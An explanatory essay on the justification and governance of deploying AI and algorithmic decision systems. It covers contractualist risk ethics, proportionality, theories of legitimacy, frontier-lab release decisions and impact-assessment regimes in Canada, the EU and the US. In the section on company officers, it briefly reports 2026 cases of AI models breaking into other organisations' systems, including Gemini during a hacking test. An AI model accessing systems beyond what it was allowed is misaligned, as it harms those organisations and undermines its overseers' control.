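The ex ante view avoids this result, because a user might reasonably accept such a small risk for herself in return for the benefits. Scanlon first held that a low probability of harm affects how much care people must take, but doesn't reduce the victim's complaint. He has since moved towards the ex ante view. *The Luckless and the Doomed*, by contrast, defends ex post contractualism as a viable view and considers how it can best allow valuable activities. One possible defence is that a ban also has victims. If the chatbot's medical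 advice saves some people who would otherwise die, their objections to banning it are as strong as the objections to allowing it from the people it kills. This defence works for ambulances and perhaps for chatbots, but not for a harmless-looking game that will kill one player in a billion.

Neither view gives enough weight to the size of a disaster. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance that a single event kills all 500 million users gives each user the same risk of death as 500 scattered deaths among them would, so the ex ante view treats the two cases alike. Most people and most regulators would regard the single event as worse. So a developer that could justify its model to each person separately might still need to meet a limit on large accidents.

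### When many people have weaker claims

Suppose the adjusted model cannot be built, and the agency must choose between its caseworkers and the original model. Compared with the caseworkers, the model raises a tenant's risk of being wrongly stopped by 8.9 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 3.5 points. Each tenant therefore has a stronger objection to the model than anyone else has to the caseworkers, so the ex ante view favours the caseworkers, even though they wrongly stop 220 more people.

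This is a serious objection to comparing people one at a time. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the same tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He argues that ex ante contractualism captures many intuitions about such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

Frick's vaccine argument doesn't apply here, because it works only when the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit, whereas the agency's choice harms one group and benefits another. The most promising reply is to add up claims only when they are of similar strength, as Alex Voorhoeve argued in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A taxpayer's 60p is then irrelevant to whether a family should lose its income, however many taxpayers there are. But another applicant's 3.5 points are arguably close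 enough to a tenant's 8.9 to count, and if so, the 8,800 people with the weaker claim outweigh the 1,000 tenants.

This seems the right verdict if those are the only options. It also means the view needs a threshold for similarity, which the theory doesn't supply. A defender of the tenants could set the threshold so that 3.5 points don't count. The objection has less force in practice, because an agency can usually do something between keeping a bad system and adopting an unfair one. For example, it could leave the tenants with the caseworkers and use the model for everyone else. The tenants would then have a 5.1% chance of a wrongful stop and everyone else 1.6%, or about 191 wrongful stops in all, and nobody would be at greater risk than before.

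### Does proportionality hide a weighing of interests?

Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that the proportionality test reduces rights to interests and balances them under a pretence of neutrality, although they share no common scale. On this objection, fair balance is the net-benefit standard applied without quantifying benefits and harms. *Bridges* offers some support for the objection. The judges said that balancing "calls for judgement", and they weighed two arrests and an identification against a moment's processing of one man's data. They did not say how many arrests would justify a longer or more intrusive scan.

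Robert Alexy, the German legal theorist who did most to defend balancing, replies that judges can weigh rationally without exact quantities. They can grade both the interference with a right and the importance of the competing aim as light, moderate or serious, and give reasons for each grade. This is plausible for clear cases, such as a serious interference for a trivial purpose, which anyone would judge disproportionate. It helps much less when both grades are moderate, and a judge who grades six weeks without benefits as a moderate interference has already largely decided the case.

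A better reply is that weighing interests is only one part of the test. South Wales Police lost before the court reached that part, because its officers had too much discretion. The Dutch state lost at the weighing stage, but only because its secrecy made the necessary comparison impossible to check, and the judges never had to decide how much privacy €153 million was worth. If the benefits agency had to defend the original model in court, the tenants' lawyers could start with the audit it should have done and the payments it didn't need to freeze. A judge would have to weigh interests only if the agency had good answers on both points.

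## Who has the authority to deploy, and what reasons they owe

An authority standard requires that somebody with legitimacy approve a deployment, however good its effects are. Legitimacy is the rightful standing to make a decision that binds other people or exposes them to risk. A judge has it, so if a judge orders the benefits agency to stop using its model, the agency has to obey. The agency could ignore the same order from a rival software company, even with the same reasoning, because the company has no such standing.

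Suppose a contractor who maintains the agency's computers switches on the adjusted model without asking anyone, and every honest applicant's chance of a wrongful stop falls from 5.1% to 3%. The applicants are better off, but the contractor had no authority to decide how the state would treat them.

Philosophers disagree about why this is wrong. Instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson think that people deserve power over others only if giving it to them tends to produce good results, so they object to the contractor because people who act like this usually make things worse. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing the right answer doesn't give anyone authority over others. A surgeon who knows better than her patient whether an operation is wise still needs his consent. If the contractor were right every time, an instrumentalist would have little left to object to,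 but Estlund's objection would be just as strong.

### What the public accepts

Acceptance is the fact that people put up with a system, while acceptability is the normative claim that they have good enough reason to. For example, drivers accepted leaded petrol for decades while it was poisoning their children.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) measured acceptance of an unusually wide range of AI uses. Its list of 100, half personal and half organisational, included deciding who is eligible for government benefits. The 589 American participants matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and each saw 12 uses drawn at random from one half of the list. They reported their experience of each use, ticked any of five qualities that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability),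 and then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

Thanking an AI assistant had the highest average rating, 6.01, and letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest, 1.31. Letting AI set criminal sentences without human review scored 1.85. The researchers predicted the rating of each use from a model fitted to the other 99, and the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. A perceived loss of accountability clearly lowered acceptance of organisational uses but made almost no difference to personal ones, so people seem to care who answers for a decision when an institution makes it.

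The 91.4% describes averages, which are much easier to predict than one person's opinion. The same people also supplied both the qualities and the ratings, so somebody may tick "dishonest" just because she dislikes a use. As a check, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who found a use acceptable and people who didn't. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot. The sample was entirely American, and the survey recorded what people said about a one-line description, without telling them who had authorised the use.

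Even a perfect forecast of whether people will accept a system wouldn't show that deploying it is acceptable. If the agency polled its honest applicants about the original model, the 8,800 whose risk it lowers could outvote the 1,000 tenants whose risk it nearly triples. Deployment may also be part of why people accept a system. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a use tended to find it more acceptable, even in organisations, where they may have had no choice about it. The study can't show that experience causes acceptance, but if experience does have that effect, an agency could deploy a system first and later cite the public's acceptance as its permission.

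### Reasons that everyone could accept

Reuben Binns proposed a different test in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), which depends on the reasons a decision-maker can offer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organisation that uses an algorithm to decide about people owes them a justification, which they may assess and reject.
2. Every such algorithm rests on assumptions about what counts as good evidence and about what matters morally.
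3. Reasonable people disagree about both, so a justification that appeals only to the organisation's own outlook gives many of them no reason to accept the decision.

Therefore, the organisation must justify its algorithm by principles that all reasonable people could accept despite their other disagreements.

This is the idea of public reason, which John Rawls and others developed for laws and constitutions. It excludes some justifications. If an official defended the shared-address indicator by saying that unmarried people shouldn't live together, the tenants could reject that as a private moral doctrine. She would be offering the right kind of reason if she said that shared addresses often conceal an undeclared partner. She and the tenants could then argue about whether that was true and whether it justified a 14% chance of a wrongful flag.

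Public reason helps much less with that last question. The two officials who disagreed about the original model could each appeal to saving public money and sparing the innocent, reasons anyone could accept. Both officials' standards therefore pass Binns's test, which gives no basis for choosing between them. A defender could reply that public reason only has to narrow the options, and that a legislature or other authorised body should then choose. That seems right, but the choice then depends on who has authority.

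The first premise is also easier to accept for a welfare office than for a business. A music service probably doesn't owe its listeners a justification in terms of public reason for choosing the next song. Binns's argument applies to a company only if it has something more like the state's power over people.

### Explanations owed to the community

Seth Lazar's account of legitimacy covers private as well as public power. He uses the term "automatic authorities" for automated systems that substantially determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, which he circulated in 2022, argues in these steps:

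1. People use complex and secret computational systems to create new power over others or to intensify the power they already have.
2. Such power is generally permissible only if its holders use it through fair procedures and have the proper authority to use it.
3. Neither condition holds unless reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it holds.
4. They can determine this only if the powerful explain how they make decisions, including how they use their computational tools.

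Therefore, whoever governs people with an opaque system owes the community an explanation.

Explaining a decision to the person concerned may not be enough. If the agency wrote to a tenant, "We flagged you because four unrelated adults live at your address," she would know what to dispute in her own case, but not that the model flags one honest tenant in seven. Somebody has to be able to see the results for everyone the model screens, and nobody outside the Dutch government could do that with SyRI.

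The third premise is the most questionable. An election can be fair even if the records burn before anyone checks them, which suggests that power can be legitimate even when nobody can show that it is. Lazar needs the stronger claim that being impossible to check itself makes power illegitimate. It is easier to defend the more modest view that people have no good reason to defer to a claim to authority they can't check, and that whoever made the system impossible to check is to blame.

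Lazar's argument doesn't require disclosing every indicator to every applicant, so it leaves room for the secrecy that fraud detection may need. The agency could publish the model's purpose, its error rates for different groups and the grounds for appeal, while an independent inspector examined the indicators. Keeping the error rates secret would be much harder to justify, since knowing them would help a cheat very little.

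### Is recognition enough?

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy sociologically, as a widespread belief among people subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri argues that AI systems already govern people, for example by ranking speech and screening applicants, and that good performance doesn't guarantee that people will recognise this power as rightful. Social media gave far more people a platform, but the public still questioned why a few companies should set the rules. Systems that lack this recognition invite resistance and a regulatory backlash. Abiri concludes that regulators should pursue legitimacy separately from alignment, by making rules in institutions that people already regard as authoritative, explaining them in familiar forms, and giving people a credible way to contest decisions.

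Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, shows why procedure alone may not be enough to justify power. Abiri grants that such bodies can make moderation less arbitrary, but they can't justify Meta or the board having so much power over public debate.

Recognition is a fact about what people believe. A survey could show that people regard the benefits agency's power as rightful, but not whether they are correct. Abiri cites Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that in China legal formalities alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see policies as more legitimate, even online censorship. If recognition were the normative standard, a government could make censorship more justified just by publishing rules for it.

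Abiri's own warning about "legitimacy-washing" raises the same problem. A company that holds consultations and ignores the answers will lose recognition if people notice, but if nobody ever does, it is fully legitimate by the sociological definition. Anyone who still calls the consultation a sham is relying on another standard.

David Beetham, on whose work Abiri draws, took a less purely descriptive view. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he held that power is legitimate partly because it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. A critic can then argue that the public is mistaken by its own standards. This still doesn't help the tenants if their neighbours sincerely believe that people in shared houses deserve suspicion.

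Recognition works better as a necessary condition for authority. Plausibly, nobody should keep exercising power over people who, once properly informed, regard it as wrongful. But that is a moral principle about consent and respect that needs an argument. It also depends on the duties of explanation, because people have to be properly informed for the principle to apply.

Participation may not produce a clear answer. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that cities owe residents participation, transparency and recourse when they use AI to shape public space. In one Montreal workshop, residents compared images from a model tuned to local preferences with images from the original. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 the original and 1,100 neither. A city could truthfully announce either that the tuned model had won by more than two to one or that most judgments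 expressed no preference. Mushkani wants cities to record such disagreement and negotiate over it openly, which requires someone with the authority to end the negotiation.

### Does accuracy confer authority?

Many organisations defend an algorithm by saying that it is more accurate, cheaper and fairer than what it replaces. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, 2023) challenges this defence for systems that make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures. It examines eight consequential examples, including COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and a tool that screens reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

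Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring flaws. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a judge who knows that a defendant is likely to miss a court date still doesn't know whether jail would be better than a text-message reminder. Developers often predict a poor substitute for what they care about, such as arrest instead of crime. The people in the training data may differ from the people the system will judge. Some social outcomes are very hard for anyone to predict. Systems perform unequally across groups, and technical corrections can't fully fix this. People struggle to contest the results, and they change their behaviour to suit what the system measures.

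There is good evidence that prediction has limits. In a competition that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict outcomes for children and their families, including school grades and eviction, from thousands of facts about each family. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables.

According to Wang and colleagues, the flaws apply to all eight examples and redesign can't easily remove them. The usual argument for presuming such systems legitimate therefore fails, and developers should have to justify each one. But eight examples can't establish how often the flaws are serious, and a flaw that is present may be small. The benefits agency's model falls just outside the category because it estimates whether an application already contains fraud. It avoids some of the difficulty of predicting the future, but it could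 easily have most of the other flaws.

One reply is that human decision-makers have many of the same flaws. Judges can't see the future either, they treat some groups worse than others, and they may jail a defendant who would have come to court if reminded. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York bail records to predict failure to appear. In their simulations, following its ranking could have cut such failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. They had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the figure is less precise than it looks, but the gain is large enough to take seriously.

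This reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to keep the human system merely because it is human. It shows less about legitimacy, because judges get their authority from laws that appoint them, require them to give reasons and let defendants appeal, not from being accurate. A better predictor could be an excellent reason for a legislature to change the bail system, but it wouldn't entitle the software's vendor, or a contractor with access to the software, to make that change.

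### Company officers and everyone else

At OpenAI and Anthropic, company officers normally make the final decision to release a model, although Anthropic's policy also requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases. The law and the shareholders authorise the officers to run the company, and customers agree to its terms, but neither obviously gives the officers the right to impose a model's risks on people who never agreed to them.

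This has already happened on a small scale. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases in 2026 of models breaking into other organisations' systems. In May, Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test of its hacking abilities. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Google may have had sensible reasons for running the test, but on Lazar's view, the public couldn't judge whether it was using its power properly until it disclosed what had happened.

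On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new frontier models and moving the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

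The pause may well have been the right decision, and waiting is a real sacrifice for a company with rivals close behind. But Anthropic kept all the authority: it decided when to stop, and it will decide what counts as enough progress to start again. In the same essay, Amodei rejects a halt to AI development because authoritarian states might develop it first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. That promise depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, and thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out it was wrong.

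Amodei calls for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or outside organisations that they license, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Under his proposal, the testers could block models that posed an unacceptable risk, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He also wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In another essay, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which need technical testing before they may fly, and proposes that the authorities should be able to prevent or reverse a release.

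In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by legally requiring outside audits of frontier developers. An audit requirement lets auditors inspect and criticise a developer, but it doesn't give them the power to refuse a release.

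| Arrangement | Who gains a power | Who has the last word on release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause | Nobody | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Auditors and board committees, so far as companies cooperate | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditors, by law | The developer |
| Amodei's proposal | Government agencies and the testers they license | The agency or tester, if it finds the risk unacceptable |

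An auditor's authority also depends on who sets the standard. If a developer writes the standard and an auditor checks compliance with it, the developer keeps the more important power. Thezvi asks who would decide what a risk report must contain and whether it was good enough, and points out that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and another for its own use.

Amodei's proposal would transfer authority from companies to a government agency, which would still have to define "unacceptable risk." Aviation regulators have detailed standards for what counts as a safe aircraft, but nobody has an equivalent for frontier models. An agency that answers to Congress and the courts has a better claim than a company's officers to decide how much risk Americans should bear. That claim doesn't extend to deciding for a farmer in Kenya, who gains no say under any of the four arrangements.

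Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. This would leave courts with some authority over harms that the testers missed. Somebody who suffered such a harm could demand reasons from the developer directly, though only afterward.

### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers know their models best and see failures that never reach the public. They can also act fastest. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw can withdraw a model within hours, while an agency may need weeks to understand the problem.

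Developers' knowledge of their own systems is a strong argument for making them responsible for finding and fixing faults. It is a weaker argument for letting them decide whether to deploy, because a regulator can require them to share what they know and still make the decision itself. Aircraft manufacturers understand their aircraft better than regulators do, but they still need regulators to certify them. However, a regulator that depends on a manufacturer for information may approve things it shouldn't, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

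Another concern is the regulator's own power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He adds that incumbents could shut out newcomers if only companies with large legal teams can meet the rules. Both dangers are real. An official could hold back a favoured company's rival or demand political concessions for a licence, and patients could lose access to a useful medical model without learning why.

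An agency that decides whether a model may be released should have the same duties as anyone else with power. It should publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and allow appeals to a court. Few people outside a company can challenge its decision to release a model in a comparable way. But if a country's agencies and courts were too corrupt or too weak to meet those duties, it might be less bad to let developers decide and sue them afterwards.

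The best argument for letting developers decide what to deploy is based on liberty. In a free society, people may usually make and sell things without asking permission, and customers who dislike a product can refuse it. This argument covers many AI products, because their risks fall mostly on people who choose to use them and their makers can correct mistakes. It does little to justify deployment by the benefits agency, whose applicants can't take their claims to a competitor, or the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The weapon's victims may never have been customers, and withdrawing the model afterwards wouldn't help them.

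## Algorithmic impact assessments

Algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) are a way to find out and record what a system will do to people, which someone with full authority to deploy it can know very little about. Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed them for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), borrowing partly from the environmental reviews that American agencies write before approving a dam or a highway.

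Most assessments follow roughly the same steps. Staff first settle what decision the system will make or inform, whom it affects, and which parts of the process count as "the system". This choice of scope can matter more than any later step. If the benefits agency assesses only the model that flags applications, the assessment will leave out the six-week freeze on payments, which belongs to another procedure. Staff then list the likely effects, ask affected people and outside experts what is missing from the list, rate how serious each effect is, and choose measures to reduce it. A senior official signs the result, the agency publishes some or all of it, and staff revise it when the system changes.

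### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire whose answers add up to a score. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
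| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The impact questions cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment, and also how long a decision lasts and whether it is reversible. The data questions include whether the system uses personal information and what its security classification is. A department earns mitigation points for audit trails, a way for people to challenge decisions, data quality checks and privacy protections.

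A department takes 15% off its raw impact score if it earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 or more. Below that threshold, it gets no deduction.

Suppose the benefits agency were Canadian and its model had a raw impact score of 90 out of 169, or 53%, which falls in Level III of four. A mitigation score of 61 would leave the model there, but a score of 62 would make its current score 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, and lower it to Level II.

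| Level | Score | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | No peer review and no special notice to the people affected |
| II, moderate impact | 26–50% | Peer review and public notice; the system may decide without a person |
| III, high impact | 51–75% | The same, except that a person must make the final decision |
| IV, very high impact | 76–100% | Stricter peer review, a human final decision, and specific authority from the Treasury Board |

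The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* contains the rule on peer review. The government's undated draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, sets out the need for the Treasury Board's authority and also sends systems at Levels II to IV to a review board for government technology.

In the example, one extra mitigation point would let the agency remove the human from the final decision, although the model would still flag the same 280 honest people. The deduction gives departments a sensible incentive to adopt good practices, but it rewards them for adopting some safeguards by letting them drop another. The agency could earn the deduction without any points for consultation, because the other mitigation measures are worth up to 67 points.

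### What the score leaves out

Adding up points requires weights, so the questionnaire's designers had to make value judgments much like the choice of w in the net-benefit formula. Some of these judgments look odd. A system with the maximum score for impact and decision and zero for everything else would get 60 of 169 points (36%), which puts it in Level II. To reach Level IV, it would also need about 68 of the 109 points available for project, design, algorithm and data. Scores in these areas probably tend to rise together in practice, since a system that affects people severely will usually hold personal data about them. Still, a simple rules-based program that could wrongly end someone's only income might score lower than a less harmful system with messier data.

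The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is incautious for risk questions, because a department that has never checked whether its decisions are reversible gets the same score as one that has checked and found that they are. Requiring the highest-scoring option when a department doesn't know the answer to a risk question would put the burden of proof on the department and give it a reason to investigate.

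No score rules out deployment. A system with all 169 points would be in Level IV, even after the deduction lowered its score to 85%. The Treasury Board could refuse to authorize it, but the score doesn't provide a test for when it should. The clearest prohibition is procedural. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete the assessment and release the final results before the system goes into production. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows that officials later added "approving" to this duty, but the approval applies to the results of the assessment.

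Canada's tool therefore does somewhat more than describe a system. It includes a standard for how much protection a system needs, given its score, but no standard for whether the department should use the system at all.

### Rules elsewhere

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of many high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists the six things a deployer must record: the process in which it will use the system; how long and how often it will use it; who is likely to be affected; the specific risks of harm to those people; the arrangements for human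 oversight; and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It doesn't have to wait for permission, and Article 27 doesn't specify any result that would rule the system out. Article 5 prohibits some uses of AI by category, regardless of the assessment's results. The amending regulation published by the Council of the EU (2026) moved the start date for Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

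The same amendments let a deployer reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. The digital rights network EDRi worries in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut, narrowing the assessment to data protection. The danger is real, since a deployer might analyse who can see an applicant's file and overlook her frozen payment. But the data protection assessment is more demanding in one respect, because it must address whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate, which is not among the six items in Article 27. If a high risk remains, the organization must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing.

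The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted a voluntary method called HUDERIA in 2024. It has four parts: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for mitigation. Assessors rate each possible harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law by its scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood. The first part also includes a preliminary judgment of whether AI is an appropriate solution to the problem, so assessors can recommend against deployment early, but HUDERIA does not set a level of harm at which they must do so.

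ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), a voluntary international standard, advises organizations on when to assess an AI system, who should do it and what to record. It also advises them to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses and to have an approval process. An organization could follow this advice with strict prohibitions or very permissive rules.

American federal agencies have something closer to a rule for when to reject an AI system. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor it, train and oversee the staff who use it, and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they must stop using any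 system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The 2025 memorandum bars agencies from deploying AI without the right precautions. Its predecessor, M-24-10 of March 2024, also set a vague net-benefit standard: agencies should not use AI if its benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh its risks. The 2025 memorandum instead relies on an official's signature accepting the risk.

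| Assessment | Force | Rule for refusing deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's tool | Mandatory for federal departments | No score forbids use; Level IV needs higher authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Mandatory from December 2027 | None; the deployer notifies an authority |
| HUDERIA | Voluntary | None fixed; assessors consider early on whether AI is appropriate |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | None of its own; each organization sets thresholds |
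| US memorandum M-25-21 | Mandatory for federal agencies | Stop if the required precautions are missing, unless waived |

### Informed but unwise

Critics argue that an assessment can be complete, honest and public without giving anyone a reason to stop a deployment. It supplies the facts about the deployment (the first premise of the earlier argument) but leaves the decision-maker free to choose any standard or none.

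American environmental law has used this arrangement for half a century. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking any major action that significantly affects the environment. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a permit for a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. It held that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could have decided, under the Act, that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire herd, as long as it had first properly studied the effects.

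The Court reaffirmed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal board that approved the line had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted the board for saying too little about the extra oil drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil elsewhere. The Supreme Court called the Act purely procedural, told judges to defer to agencies about how much detail to include, and held that the board didn't have to study the effects of separate projects.

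The parallel with environmental impact statements is inexact because courts can at least send an inadequate statement back to the agency, and other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act, may forbid an action that the impact statement law allows. A purely procedural AIA requirement likewise does less harm if discrimination law and human rights law still apply to the deployment. The criticism that AIAs are purely procedural is strongest where no other law sets a limit, as often happens with new uses of AI.

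### Impacts and harms

*Seven County* also shows that somebody has to decide what counts as an impact. People who live beside a refinery breathe the same air whether or not its emissions count as an effect of the railway. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, argues more generally that impacts are constructs that experts and institutions develop so that they have something to measure, and that these constructs stand in for the harms people suffer. The measured impact may not match the harm. For example, an airport's assessment may record average noise over 24 hours, while a resident's complaint is that one cargo plane wakes her at four every morning.

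The benefits agency could make a similar mistake. It might compare wrongful flags by sex, age and ethnic background and find no difference, because nobody had thought to include shared housing as a category. Canada's questionnaire covers a system's performance for clients with a range of "identity factors", but renting a room isn't an obvious one. The assessment would then not include the tenants' 14% chance of a wrongful flag as an impact.

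Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the people harmed should have a say in defining the impacts. They don't recommend abandoning assessment, because it is hard to hold an institution accountable for something until people agree on how to describe it.

Their argument complicates the charge that AIAs are only descriptive. Choosing what to count, and how heavily to score it, requires judgments about which harms matter, so an assessment is never a neutral list of facts. An agency can thus complete a form whose wording contains value judgments that nobody defended, and still lack the judgment it needed about whether deployment is right.

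### The case for a record

Defenders of AIAs reply that an assessment can improve a decision without having to make it. A team that must describe its system before building it may notice a problem while it is still easy to fix. The document also provides a record of what the agency knew and when, and outsiders can use it to contest the decision.

*Bridges* illustrates the last point. South Wales Police had written a data protection impact assessment for live facial recognition, as British law required, but it assumed that the system didn't infringe the right to private life. The Court of Appeal found that the system did infringe that right and that the assessment was therefore deficient. This was one of the grounds on which the police lost, and Bridges couldn't have argued it if the law had required no assessment.

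Andrew Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) separates two aims of these assessments. The first is to make organizations consider a system's social effects early and reduce the harm before deployment. The second is to record their choices and tests so that regulators can learn from them. Selbst expects companies to bend the first aim to their own interests. Their lawyers will want to avoid admitting anything that could lead to liability, and managers may treat a finished form as proof that the system is safe. The second aim is easier to achieve because even a reluctant company leaves some record.

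On this view, the lack of a verdict is understandable when a technology is new. Regulators can't write prohibitions before they know which uses to forbid, and companies have most of the knowledge regulators would need. This is a good argument for requiring assessments for a few years, but it gets weaker if the assessments accumulate and nobody writes the rules they were supposed to inform. It also depends on somebody outside the organization reading them.

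### Do assessments change anything?

There is little direct evidence on the effects of impact assessments. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments: A Classroom Study* (2023), Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari studied 38 students in a university AI ethics course. Students took roles such as product manager or machine-learning scientist, and each team completed one of three existing assessments for one of two imaginary generative AI systems. Questionnaires before and after gave preliminary evidence that the exercise could change students' views of the systems' risks and of AI experts' responsibility for preventing harm. Students also complained about the forms' format and content, and doubted that the exercise was an effective way to foresee or prevent harm.

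The study shows that an assessment can affect what people think about a system, which is the first step in changing a design. But every team completed an assessment, so the results can't separate the effect of completing it from the effect of discussing the system with classmates. The students also weren't under pressure from a manager to launch a product.

In Canada the published assessments are themselves a source of evidence. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps to organize work on Employment Insurance claims gives a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put the system in Level I. The current score was also 30, so the mitigation measures hadn't earned the deduction. At that level the department needed no peer review, no special notice to claimants and no analysis of how the system affected different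 groups. Anyone who thinks that a system for sorting benefit claims deserves more scrutiny can now point to the answers and argue with them. (Comparing scores across years is harder, because, as the World Privacy Forum (2024) notes, officials have changed the scoring along the way.)

This works only for systems whose assessments are public. Soon after the directive came into force, the trade publication Research Money reported in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* that departments had submitted just one assessment, which the Treasury Board had written itself. By 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University had compiled a register of 303 automated tools, nearly all of them federal, while the government's own portal held only about 20 assessments. Many of Redden's tools probably fall outside the directive, which covers administrative decisions and not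 every use of AI, so the gap doesn't measure non-compliance, but it does show how little of the government's AI the public can examine this way. People consulted for a review of the directive also wanted assessments to be better and easier to find, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. The scoring itself was one of the issues left for later reviews.

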